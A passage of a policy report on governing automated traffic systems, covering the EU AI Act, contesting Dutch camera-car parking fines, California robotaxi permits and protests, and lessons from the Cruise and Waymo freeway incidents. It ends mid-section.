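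The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, but it is not obvious which systems this covers. Software that prevents conflicting green lights would seem to qualify, because its failure could kill someone, but software that only divides up waiting time, within limits that separate equipment enforces, may not. Article 14 might therefore not help the pedestrians in Pittsburgh who waited longer at corners.

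Enforcement cameras don't clearly fit the list either. Its law enforcement entries include tools that assess the reliability of evidence or profile people in criminal investigations. A camera that detects a phone doesn't clearly do either, and many European countries treat offences like phone use at the wheel as administrative rather than criminal. A European copy of the Queensland programme could well fall outside Article 14, even though human review is the programme's main protection against wrongful fines.

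The Act leaves vehicles mostly to the EU's existing rules for approving new types of vehicle, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to a robotaxi or its remote assistants. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI. This makes some sense, since requiring a stop button is little help when a car is about to hit someone. But it also means the protection depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

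These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. A city that buys a signal controller or a camera system before the duties begin can write the same requirements into the contract, along with a limit on how many images a reviewer must check per hour.

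## Letting people challenge a decision or a deployment

Limiting how many images a reviewer checks per hour should reduce wrongful fines, but some will still be issued, and the people who receive them need a way to get them cancelled. Contestation means challenging an automated decision, or the use of the system itself, in front of someone who can change it. A driver who disputes a fine wants that fine cancelled, while residents who object to a camera may want the city to remove it or change its threshold. Many authorities have a procedure for appealing fines but none for complaints about cameras.

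### What a challenge needs

| | A driver disputing a fine | Residents disputing a camera scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter explaining that software flagged the car, and how to object | An announcement before the city signs the contract |
| Evidence | The photographs and the rule the reviewer applied | Error rates, thresholds and results for different groups |
| Standing | The person fined, or someone acting for them | Anyone the scheme affects, including people it never fines |
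| Decision-maker | An official who can cancel the fine | A council or regulator that can change or end the scheme |
| Deadline | A date for objecting and a date for the reply | A date by which the council must answer |
| Remedy | Cancellation, a refund, compensation for costs | A new threshold, a pause, removal of the cameras |
| Route to wider change | Officials look for the same fault in other fines | The council revises its policy, then the contract and software |

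Hirsbrunner and Kleemann (2025), in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, argue that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair. A driver can hardly prove months later that the object in the picture was a wallet. They also describe a choice for lawmakers, who can spell out the notice, deadlines and form of a challenge in advance, or simply declare a right to contest and leave the details for later. Detailed rules suit fines, because thousands of people have much the same dispute, but they suit a new kind of deployment less well, because nobody can list every sensible objection beforehand.

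A duty to inform people is weaker than a right to be informed. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, point out that North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that this creates no enforceable right, so a person can't insist on being notified if an agency forgets. They propose asking four questions of any rule: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct it. A rule that covers only the first two helps the government keep track of its systems, but gives the people affected no way to complain or get the harm corrected.

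### Disputing a Dutch parking fine

At least 40 Dutch municipalities use camera cars to check parked cars. The fines mostly concern payment rather than safety, but the figures on challenges to them are unusually complete. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), covers the whole process and includes answers from nine cities.

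The software reads each number plate and looks it up in a national register of parking rights. If it finds no parking right, it sends the photographs to a human reviewer. In four of the nine cities the reviewer always decides from a desk, in three an officer goes to look at doubtful cases, and in two an officer always goes. The fine usually arrives days later, by post or in a government online mailbox. The driver can object to the city and then go to court. In six cities, contractors handle both the parking checks and the objections, though the city remains legally responsible. Sometimes one company does both jobs, which means it judges objections to its own work.

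Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimated the national totals for 2024:

| Stage | Estimated number a year |
|---|---|
| Scans | 250–375 million |
| Fines | 3–5 million |
| Objections | 500,000–750,000 |
| Objections upheld | 300,000–450,000 |

About one fine in six leads to an objection, and 60% of objections succeed, so the cities cancel roughly one fine in ten. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reported that share as the error rate, but the true rate is probably higher because some wrongly fined drivers pay without objecting. Out of 1,000 scans, about 11 lead to fines, and one of those fines is overturned. If one more fine is wrong and nobody objects, 2 of the 11 fines are wrong (18%), although the process wrongly fined only 0.2% of the cars it scanned.

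These totals are extrapolated from a few cities to the 40 largest, and some cities also counted fines they had cancelled for other reasons. The study concludes that camera cars have sharply raised the share of wrongful fines, but it says earlier that its data are too incomplete to compare the cars with officers on foot. Objections also succeed more often in some cities than in others. According to figures gathered by the broadcaster NOS and reported in the Dutch magazine Linda, Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of objections, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. These percentages don't show whether The Hague makes fewer mistakes or is harder to persuade.

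### Nine fines and a wheel clamp

One resident told the city about a new number plate, but the city didn't save the change properly. The resident got nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp in a short time. At the 2025 maximum of €78.80 each, nine fines come to €709. The cameras may well have read the plate correctly every time, but the fact that would have cleared the resident wasn't in the photographs, just as the Queensland driver's medical letter wasn't. The resident had to object to every fine.

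The procedure made such mistakes harder to correct. When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens surveyed the nine cities in January 2025, none mentioned the camera car on the fine, and only one told drivers they could see the photographs. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where drivers fined in Amsterdam can view the photographs and appeal within six weeks. But the cities that gave their payment terms required payment within 14 to 30 days, and seven of the nine didn't suspend payment during an objection. Some have since changed this. One large city could clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines, charge €158 to release it, and tow it for another €461 if the driver didn't pay everything within 24 hours.

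Evidence about the system can be harder to get than the photographs. When someone asked for the calibration reports on Groningen's camera car, Gemeente Groningen replied that there were none, because the system only registers plates and doesn't measure anything. That may be a fair answer about calibration, but drivers still need to know how often the system misreads plates, because the software can misread a dented plate and someone can then be fined for a street they have never visited.

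Five of the nine cities had an automatic limit on repeated fines. One allowed three in two weeks before someone had to investigate, which would have spared the resident at least some of their nine fines. Another allowed some drivers to receive five a day, or fifteen in three days. A well-chosen limit helps people more than a good appeal process because it stops further fines even before people know they have been fined.

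Complaints can also reach politicians. On 9 April 2026, the member of parliament Schilder (2026), in *onterechte parkeerboetes door scanauto's*, asked ministers whether about half a million wrongful fines a year pointed to a structural problem. Without waiting for such questions, cities could check a random sample of unchallenged fines, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests, and cancel every fine that shares a fault they find. These checks matter more as scan cars take on new work. Since September 2025, Rotterdam has been testing them to detect cars parked on the pavement, which can force wheelchair users into the road. Those fines fall under traffic law, which allows eight weeks to pay.

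### Five features and six practices

Good appeals are easier to provide if designers plan for them. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, define contestable AI as systems that stay open and responsive to human intervention throughout their life, including while people are still designing them. They searched research published from 2016 to 2021 and drew out five features that a system should have and six practices for the people who build and run it. For a camera that detects phones, these might look as follows:

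| Feature | What it involves | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone | A second program checks each flag, and any disagreement goes to a person |
| Interactive control | People can correct a decision or add information | A reviewer overrides the flag |
| Explanations | How the decision came about and why it is justified | The letter shows the photograph and the rule |
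| Human review and intervention requests | People can ask someone with authority to reconsider | A driver speaks to an official who can cancel the fine |
| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can examine the whole system | The city publishes error rates |

| Practice | What it involves | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before development | Anticipating harm and deciding who may contest what | The purchasing specification includes an appeal procedure |
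| Agonistic development | Letting affected people argue over design choices | Drivers and road-safety groups dispute the threshold |
| Quality assurance during development | Testing with the people concerned and leaving time for changes | A trial that sends letters instead of fines |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Monitoring, with appeals as a source of information | Staff investigate a camera with many overturned fines |
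| Risk mitigation | Teaching people what the system can and can't do | Training on objects that resemble phones |
| Third-party oversight | Giving independent bodies access | An auditor inspects the confidential test results |

Several requirements would make a challenge fairer between the person and the authority. Whoever reviews it needs the power to change the result and access to more information than the system had. A successful challenge should lead to a new decision, a reversal or compensation. Because an appeal procedure puts the work on individuals, others should be able to represent them, and groups should be able to challenge a harm they share. Publishing past cases would help people find out that others had the same problem.

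The framework is a good checklist, but it comes mostly from theoretical work, and a feature's appearance in the literature doesn't prove that it helps anyone. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that researchers have evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners. The framework also doesn't resolve some conflicts. For instance, publishing a camera's exact threshold would help residents judge the camera but might help some drivers evade it.

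### Showing a camera car to 17 civil servants

In the 2023 study, Alfrink and colleagues used the framework to make a short concept video about an imaginary camera car that finds rubbish in the street. In the video, people feel watched, the software mistakes belongings for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date. Residents get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city then labels the car with its purpose, discards personal data, has a person check the images and retrains the software.

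Seven experts commented on a rough cut of the video. Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the finished version to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, interviewed each of them and grouped their answers into three themes.

The first theme was representation. Affluent neighbourhoods already report more rubbish and get better service, which the civil servants called "reporting inequality". If the city changed its software whenever someone complained, residents who were good at complaining would gain even more influence. Some interviewees said a change prompted by one complaint could still be right if it helped most people.

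The second was how AI fits into local democracy. An elected council's policy becomes a set of rules, which developers turn into code. When voters elect a new council, the policy changes, but nobody routinely updates the code. Elected politicians often don't understand the systems well enough to debate them, and the developers who do understand them don't answer to voters. One official also thought the city was too quick to treat people who object as difficult, and said that ten similar complaints should prompt it to look for a fault.

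The third was the city's capacity to respond. Complaints get lost between departments, and a successful pilot can take three to five years to enter daily use. Contracts typically run for three years, so the city may have to wait for the next tender to impose a new requirement. One interviewee compared the likely workload to that of freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind.

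Alfrink and colleagues drew five loops from these accounts. In the first three, people challenge a decision, the development of a system or the policy behind it. In the last two, officials study all the appeals together and pass what they learn to developers or to policymakers. Amsterdam mostly had the first two loops. The last two matter most for parking fines, since 300,000 successful objections contain a great deal of information about what is going wrong.

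The study is better evidence of the obstacles inside a city government than of how well contestation works. Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, mainly on pilots, and all of them were reacting to a short film in which every complaint succeeds. The researchers interviewed no residents.

### San Francisco and the robotaxis

Driverless taxi companies in California need permission from two state agencies. The DMV decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In December 2022 Waymo and Cruise asked the commission to let them charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

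The city's transport agencies objected in January 2023. They described cars that had stopped in traffic and held up buses, and asked the commission to let the service grow in stages and to collect more data. By early August the fire department had counted 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. The commission postponed its vote twice and questioned the companies and the emergency services. On 10 August, after hours of public comment, it approved both applications three to one. It later refused the city a rehearing.

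San Francisco had notice, a chance to object and evidence from its own crews. But the commission was deciding whether the companies had met requirements it had set in 2020, and it found that they had. The city's count of blocked fire engines also didn't show whether robotaxis block them more often per mile than human drivers do. The companies held much of the data needed for a better comparison, so the city had asked for more reporting.

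### What Californians can object to now

The commission's approval of Waymo's latest expansion shows how the procedure works today. According to California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), any person or organisation may protest within 20 days, but only on these grounds:

1. The company gave improper notice.
2. The request would break a law or commission order, or has no basis in one.
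3. The analysis or data contain material errors or omissions.
4. The same request is already pending in a formal proceeding.
5. The request needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuitable for this procedure.
6. The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, provided the protest doesn't reopen an earlier order.

If a company's request follows existing rules, people can't object to the policy behind those rules. Waymo applied in January 2026 to expand its service and add a new vehicle. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, protested, as did its taxi advisory committee. Commission staff rejected all their arguments in August without deciding whether the arguments were right.

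| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Stalled cars could block buses and trolleys | The DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road |
| Robotaxis will cost taxi drivers their jobs | This is a matter for the commission's general rulemaking |
| Cities should have a say in whether the service comes | This too belongs in the rulemaking |

Waymo had argued that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto, and that a veto would create a patchwork of local rules. The staff also received 29 supporting responses, some from blind people's organisations and cycling groups, so the dispute wasn't simply between a company and the public.

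The protest may have had some effect. San Diego's transit agency had cited the San Francisco power cut described earlier, and in May the staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars. The staff gave no sign that the protest had prompted the question. Nobody protested against Waymo's answers in the ten days allowed. The staff issued the approval on 14 August, and it took effect that day.

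Anyone can formally protest, but the permitted grounds exclude the objections many people want to raise. The staff were checking Waymo's passenger safety plan, so a blind passenger could object that it doesn't explain how to find the car. A cyclist whom a Waymo car passes too closely isn't a passenger and would have to go to the DMV, which can restrict a fleet. A city can object but can't refuse the service.

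There is good reason to keep the grounds for protest narrow, since a company that meets the published rules shouldn't have to win the same argument again in every city. This is fair only if objectors can get those rules changed elsewhere, and the commission does have an open rulemaking on robotaxis. But residents have to know which agency handles which part of a problem such as a stalled car. Amsterdam's civil servants preferred a single phone line, with staff sorting the calls, and California's agencies could accept protests in one place and sort them the same way.

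Standing can be a bigger obstacle elsewhere, because many procedures require a decision addressed to the person complaining. A pedestrian who waits too long at a crossing never receives one. A case from Dilbeek, Belgium, suggests a broader test. A resident wanted access to a permit zone but refused to hand over personal data. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Beslissing ten gronde 56/2026* (2026) records its inspectors' finding that he had a sufficient interest to complain even though the town hadn't processed his data. In October 2024, 20 months after the authority asked for an investigation, the inspector-general ordered the town to suspend the processing.

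### A right to override traffic signals

A complaint usually leaves the system running while officials consider it. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes a way to interrupt it sooner. Any resident could request an override of automated traffic signals, building controls or electricity supply, but the power to act would rest with three bodies:

| Who acts | When | For how long |
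|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Immediate danger | Up to 4 hours |
| Municipal controller | A measure of fairness, access or service passes its limit | Up to 72 hours |
| Civic board that includes community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | Up to 30 days |

An override would switch the signals to a fallback plan that engineers had tested, with fixed timings, a walk phase in every cycle, a red light of at most 60 seconds for pedestrians, and priority for buses on certain routes.

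This power is part of a process called the deliberative audit. Before launch, officials and community organisations agree on whom to protect, walk through scenarios, watch the software run without letting it control anything, and rehearse an override. The city then publishes its reasons for going ahead. After an incident, it holds a review and publishes a report.

Mushkani tested the idea on a simulated grid of 16 junctions, where an override began if the median pedestrian wait near sensitive places exceeded 60 seconds or buses became too irregular. The average pedestrian wait fell from 102.8 to 54.6 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. On average, each pedestrian saved about eight times as much time as each vehicle lost, so total delay would fall if there were at least one pedestrian for every eight vehicles.

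The simulation, which used synthetic data, shows that the fallback plan treats pedestrians better than a controller designed for traffic flow, which is unsurprising. It provides little evidence about the right to override, because it did not include residents, a board or arguments. Community and municipal organisations helped choose what to measure and took part in rehearsals, but they did not endorse the limits.

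One of those limits also protects people less than the proposal suggests. It compares the harm to a designated group, $H_g$, with the harm to everyone else, $H_o$, each divided by a baseline $B$ such as demand or the number of trips:

$$D = \frac{H_g / B_g}{H_o / B_o}$$

An override begins when $D$ reaches 1.2. Keeping $D$ within the limit at every moment doesn't always keep it there over a longer period, although Mushkani offers a proof that it does. Suppose everyone waits 20 seconds to cross in the morning and 80 in the evening, so that $D$ is always 1. If 90% of older people's crossings are in the evening and 90% of other people's are in the morning, older people wait 74 seconds on average and the others 26. Over the day, $D$ is 2.8. A city that adopted the fallback would also have to check $D$ over the whole day.

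The proposal's best features are the time limits and the tested fallback, which make it safer to act before all the evidence is available. But when an override expires, the old controller returns unless somebody has changed it. A city should try the arrangement at a few real junctions and record who asks for overrides, how long each decision takes and what changes afterwards.

### Delay, influence and obstruction

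Challenges are slow. The Dilbeek resident waited at least 20 months for a suspension, and Waymo waited six and a half months for its approval. What happens while a decision is pending often matters more than the deadline. Authorities can reduce the harm from delay without rushing the decision, for example by suspending payment of a disputed fine or using a temporary fallback.

Complaints favour people with time, money and confidence. Suppose a city wrongly fines 1,000 drivers in each of two districts, and 60% object in the richer one but only 20% in the poorer. Judging by complaints, the richer district's cameras would seem to make three times as many mistakes. If the city repaired those first, it would help the people who were already more likely to get refunds. Free help narrows the gap, and Dutch drivers can use a service that objects on their behalf. But the best correction is to check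 a random sample of unchallenged fines, because that doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

Some people will use a challenge to block a measure that saves lives. Mushkani acknowledges this risk of strategic overrides. If a city's speed cameras prevent 12 deaths a year, a 30-day pause would lead to about one additional death on average. Whoever decides on the pause should see that estimate beside the number of wrongful fines. There may be a milder remedy, such as sending warning letters while engineers correct the fault. A self-interested objector can still be right. San Diego's transit agency wanted to protect the taxi trade, but its worry about blocked trolley tracks deserved an answer.

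### After a split-second manoeuvre

An appeal can't stop a robotaxi while it is passing a cyclist too closely, so contestation can't replace safe design or testing. But the car will probably pass the next cyclist in much the same way, so a correction can still protect later cyclists. If one in a hundred of Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California included such a pass, and a correction took ten weeks, about 36,000 cyclists would be passed too closely before it took effect.

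To challenge how closely a car passed her, a cyclist would need a visible number on the car, somewhere to report it, and a rule that the company must keep its recordings until the complaint deadline. An official could then compare the recorded gap with the authority's published minimum. If the car left less room than that, the company has a fault to repair. If it left enough room but she was still frightened, she is disputing the minimum itself, and her complaint should go to whoever set it.

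## Learning from incidents and revising the rules

When a cyclist complains about a close pass, the company may need to repair its software, or the authority may need to change the minimum gap. In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this kind of repair single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects an error but keeps its goal. Changing the minimum would be double-loop learning, because the authority would also revise the goal or assumption behind the problem. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which switches on the heating when a room gets too cold but can't assess whether its setting is sensible.

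Reflexive learning means using experience both to fix faults and to question goals. Most incidents need only a repair, and an authority that reconsidered its goals whenever a sensor broke would get little done. In practice, however, organisations more often question their goals too little. Argyris and Schön thought organisations tend to avoid this questioning, which they called double-loop learning, partly because it can embarrass the people who chose the goals.

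### Who learns from a crash

A company that retrains its software after a crash may make its own cars safer while regulators, rival companies and other road users learn nothing. Jack Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018) therefore asks who learns what, and how. Stilgoe argues that governing these cars in the public interest means improving social learning, the process by which a society comes to understand a new technology.

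Stilgoe's main case is the fatal 2016 Tesla crash described earlier, from which two American agencies drew different lessons. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Tesla hadn't designed the car's emergency braking to respond to a truck crossing its path, so the system hadn't malfunctioned when judged against its design.

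The NTSB, which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate carmakers, questioned the assumption that drivers would keep watching the road. It concluded that Tesla's design had let the driver rely on the automation for too long, so it recommended restricting where such systems could operate.

### A cycle for revising rules

An authority is more likely to question an assumption if it has decided beforehand what would count as evidence against it. For a rule about passing cyclists, the whole cycle might look like this:

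1. Record the assumptions behind the rule, such as "cyclists feel safe if a car leaves them 1.5 metres".
2. Choose a sign that each assumption is failing, and the level at which someone must act. Here it could be the number of complaints about passes that met the minimum.
3. Require companies to report those signs, including near misses.
4. Have someone independent investigate. This person shouldn't work for the company or for the regulator, which may have approved the rule.
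5. Restrict the system while the cause is unknown, but no more widely than the danger requires.
6. Revise whatever failed, whether it was the software, the rule or the goal.
7. Publish the findings and the reasons for the revision, then update the recorded assumptions.

The order isn't strict, since a serious danger may justify a restriction before the investigation is finished. But the authority should decide which signs matter before the system goes into service, because after an incident everyone involved has a reason to argue that it does or doesn't count.

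### Writing down what could fail

El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, offer a way to carry out the first two steps. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is an engineering method for finding dangers in how people, organisations and machines interact, as well as in parts that break. In their four-stage adaptation, analysts list everyone and everything that influences safety, model the instructions and feedback between them, list what each assumes about the others, and monitor those assumptions for as long as the system is in use.

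To find the assumptions, analysts ask five questions about each instruction or piece of feedback. For the temporary signs at roadworks, the answers are roughly these:

| Question | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Availability: is it there when people need it? | The signs are in place and working whenever the work zone is active |
| Timing: does it arrive soon enough? | Workers put up the signs before work starts and update them promptly when the layout changes |
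| Accuracy: is it correct and clear? | The messages match the approved plan, and people can read them |
| Authority: who may issue or change it? | The designated traffic manager has approved every change |
| Boundary: where and when is it valid? | The layout stays within the physical and weather limits in the plan |

Each assumption then needs an indicator and someone to watch it. To check that the signs are accurate, a work-zone safety manager would track the share of sites with an approved plan, the faults that audits find and how much of the time the electronic signs work. If the figures get worse, the manager can order repairs, further audits or crash cushions. Some assumptions, such as that staff are still competent, are impossible to measure continuously, so they need periodic checks of training records.

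El Badaoui and colleagues applied their method to British roads only on paper, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents crashes. The method requires a threshold for each indicator, but their worked examples don't include any. Without a threshold, a manager who sees that the signs worked 93% of the time won't know whether to act.

A more serious weakness of the roadworks example is that all five assumptions could hold while a driverless car drove past the signs, because they cover the message the road operator sends but not whether the vehicle understands it. A city with robotaxis would need to add the assumption that every vehicle recognises a closure and stays out, and treat any incursion as a warning that this assumption may not hold. The method can accommodate this, but only if someone thinks to include feedback from vehicles to the road operator.

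The method also works better for factual assumptions than for value assumptions. The signs at a site could match the approved plan while the plan sends wheelchair users into traffic. An authority therefore has to separately review whom its plans are supposed to protect.

### Agreeing on what counts as a near miss

Serious crashes at a single junction are usually too rare to give an early warning, so some authorities count near misses instead. Transport for West Midlands, an English transport authority, added near-miss detection to 40 of its 440 sensors with the sensor company VivaCity. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, the software at first mistook bicycles on car racks for near misses. It also produced more footage than the small road safety team could check.

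Teaching the software to ignore bicycle racks is single-loop learning. The partners also had to agree on what counted as a near miss. Analysts and developers watched clips together, refined the definition and built tools to filter the results. Their definition contains a value assumption, because somebody must decide, for instance, whether to count a pedestrian who calmly steps back from a turning car. If only the closest encounters count, a junction that frightens people every day may look safe.

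One of the sites was a junction in Coventry that residents had already called unsafe. It had a wide mouth and little space for pedestrians to wait partway across. Engineers narrowed the mouth, extended the pavement and added a central island. Validated near misses involving pedestrians then fell by 88.5%.

That is a large improvement, but it comes from one junction and measures near misses rather than injuries. The comparison is fair only if the partners used the same definition of a near miss before and after the redesign, and the project kept refining that definition. The account also comes from a discussion between the supplier and its client. Still, the result is plausible because a narrower junction mouth gives pedestrians less road to cross and usually makes drivers turn more slowly.

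Callum Bick, an analyst at the authority, said they had started with too many sensors, which produced hundreds of records a month. A duty to report near misses is therefore of little use without funding for staff to read the reports. VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, argued that a system that is 70–80% right in twice as many places is often better than a precise one in a few. That standard is reasonable for deciding where to send an engineer, who will look at the junction before changing it, but it would be far too low for issuing fines.

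### Cruise's crash in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor crash makes sense because a stationary car blocks the road, a problem San Francisco's transport agencies had complained about that year. But it's only safe if nobody is under the car. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. A broader revision would have required any car that may have hit a person to stay still until someone had checked underneath it.

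The California DMV could easily have missed the problem. Cruise employees showed its officials a video at a meeting the day after the crash. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, that it learned about the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise has since lost both permits, according to the California State Assembly.

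Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. By then more than 100 employees knew about it. The firm found no proof of a deliberate plan to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

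Anyone who saw only the first part of the video could reasonably have concluded that the robotaxi had done well, since it braked hard for a woman another driver's car had thrown in front of it. They would have had no reason to question the pull-over rule. Whether or not Cruise meant to mislead anyone, regulators shouldn't have to rely on a company's presentation to find out what happened. They need the right to copy the original recordings soon after a crash.

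### Waymo's first freeway failures

Parks notes in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Police1 reported that passengers around San Francisco could travel 45 miles from near City Hall to San Jose's airport.

The first known problems came in Phoenix, where six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo described these events in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An internal committee restricted freeway driving until the company introduced operational measures, including better awareness of freeway closures.

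On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The company stopped its freeway service the next day. In a statement quoted in FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, it said it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings" into its software. It added that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

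On 8 June Waymo decided to recall the driving software on 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Failing to recognise a construction zone is an error by anyone's standard, but the order of priority is a value assumption. A car that enters a closed lane to avoid some other danger may protect its passengers by putting construction workers at risk. The filing doesn't specify what the other hazards were or who decided how to rank them.

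According to the version of the filing that NHTSA published in July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let its remote assistants do more to help a car that enters a construction zone. It began updating the fleet on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

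Waymo had therefore changed how it ranked risks as well as fixing errors, but in its public statement in June it referred only to "an area of improvement regarding performance" (Quartz, 2026). In the filing, Waymo mentions only its own committees as reviewers of the problem and describes no role for construction workers, who had an obvious interest in the new ranking.

### California's power to restrict part of a fleet

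California changed its rules between the failures in Phoenix and those in the Bay Area. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), published on 28 April, the California DMV announced that it could now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate. Suspending an entire permit, as the DMV did with Cruise, is so drastic that a regulator may wait too long to do it. A restriction on freeways lets the regulator act on a freeway problem without stopping thousands of trips on city streets.

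The rules also expand what companies must report. They have to provide data on collisions, miles driven, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Some provisions took effect at once, and the DMV is phasing in others.

Local emergency officials can also send companies an electronic order to keep their cars out of an area, and the companies must direct any cars already there to leave within two minutes. A car that receives such an order no longer has to work out from cones and flashing lights that a road is closed. The power doesn't cover planned roadworks, but the same idea would suit them too.

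### The restriction of 11 November

The June update didn't solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered or drove in closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three incidents probably involved the cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, although Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that incident to 5 November. The next day, another Waymo drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to get past police who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and a video of the encounter spread widely online.

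On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers the company's permits both to carry the public and to test without a driver. A DMV spokesman told KQED that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

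The order, which became public on 17 November, applies only in California. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that Waymo nevertheless suspended freeway rides throughout the United States, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, to evaluate its cars' performance. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

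Waymo told reporters that it was working with officials to resume the service and that nobody had been hurt on Route 101. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That description is hard to accept after 11 incursions in 40 days, following a recall for the same kind of failure.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department hasn't given a timetable.

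Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then its view of the officer was briefly blocked. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

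### What changed at each step

| Step | What changed | Did an assumption change too? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures after Phoenix, April | How cars learn about closures and respond to them | Apparently not |
| California's new rules, April | The DMV can restrict part of a service | Yes, about how narrowly a regulator can act |
| Recall, June | Recognition, speed and the ranking of hazards | Yes, about which danger comes first |
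| Return to freeways, June | Cars with updated software resumed the service | No, Waymo still judged for itself when a fix was ready |
| Restriction, November | Waymo must convince the DMV before returning | Yes, about who decides that a fix works |

The November restriction matters most because it concerns how to check any future fix. We know of 13 incursions in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Waymo's confidence in June was therefore premature, although the June update may still have helped. The fleet grew between the two periods, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier one, and the number of freeway miles in either is unknown.

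Something similar may have happened with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let its cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed, because most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it.

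The DMV could make "reliably" more precise. Suppose it wanted to be 95% confident that a car enters a closed lane fewer than once in 100,000 freeway construction zones. By the same reasoning as for deaths per mile, the cars would have to pass about 300,000 zones without entering a closed lane. That would take a long time with a specialist in every car, so Waymo would have to rely partly on simulation. Investigators would need to check that the simulated zones include the untidy layouts that real crews leave.

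### Reporting and investigation duties

Whether anyone outside a company can learn from a failure depends on what it must report and who may investigate. In late 2026 the arrangements in the United States, the United Kingdom and the UN system differ considerably:

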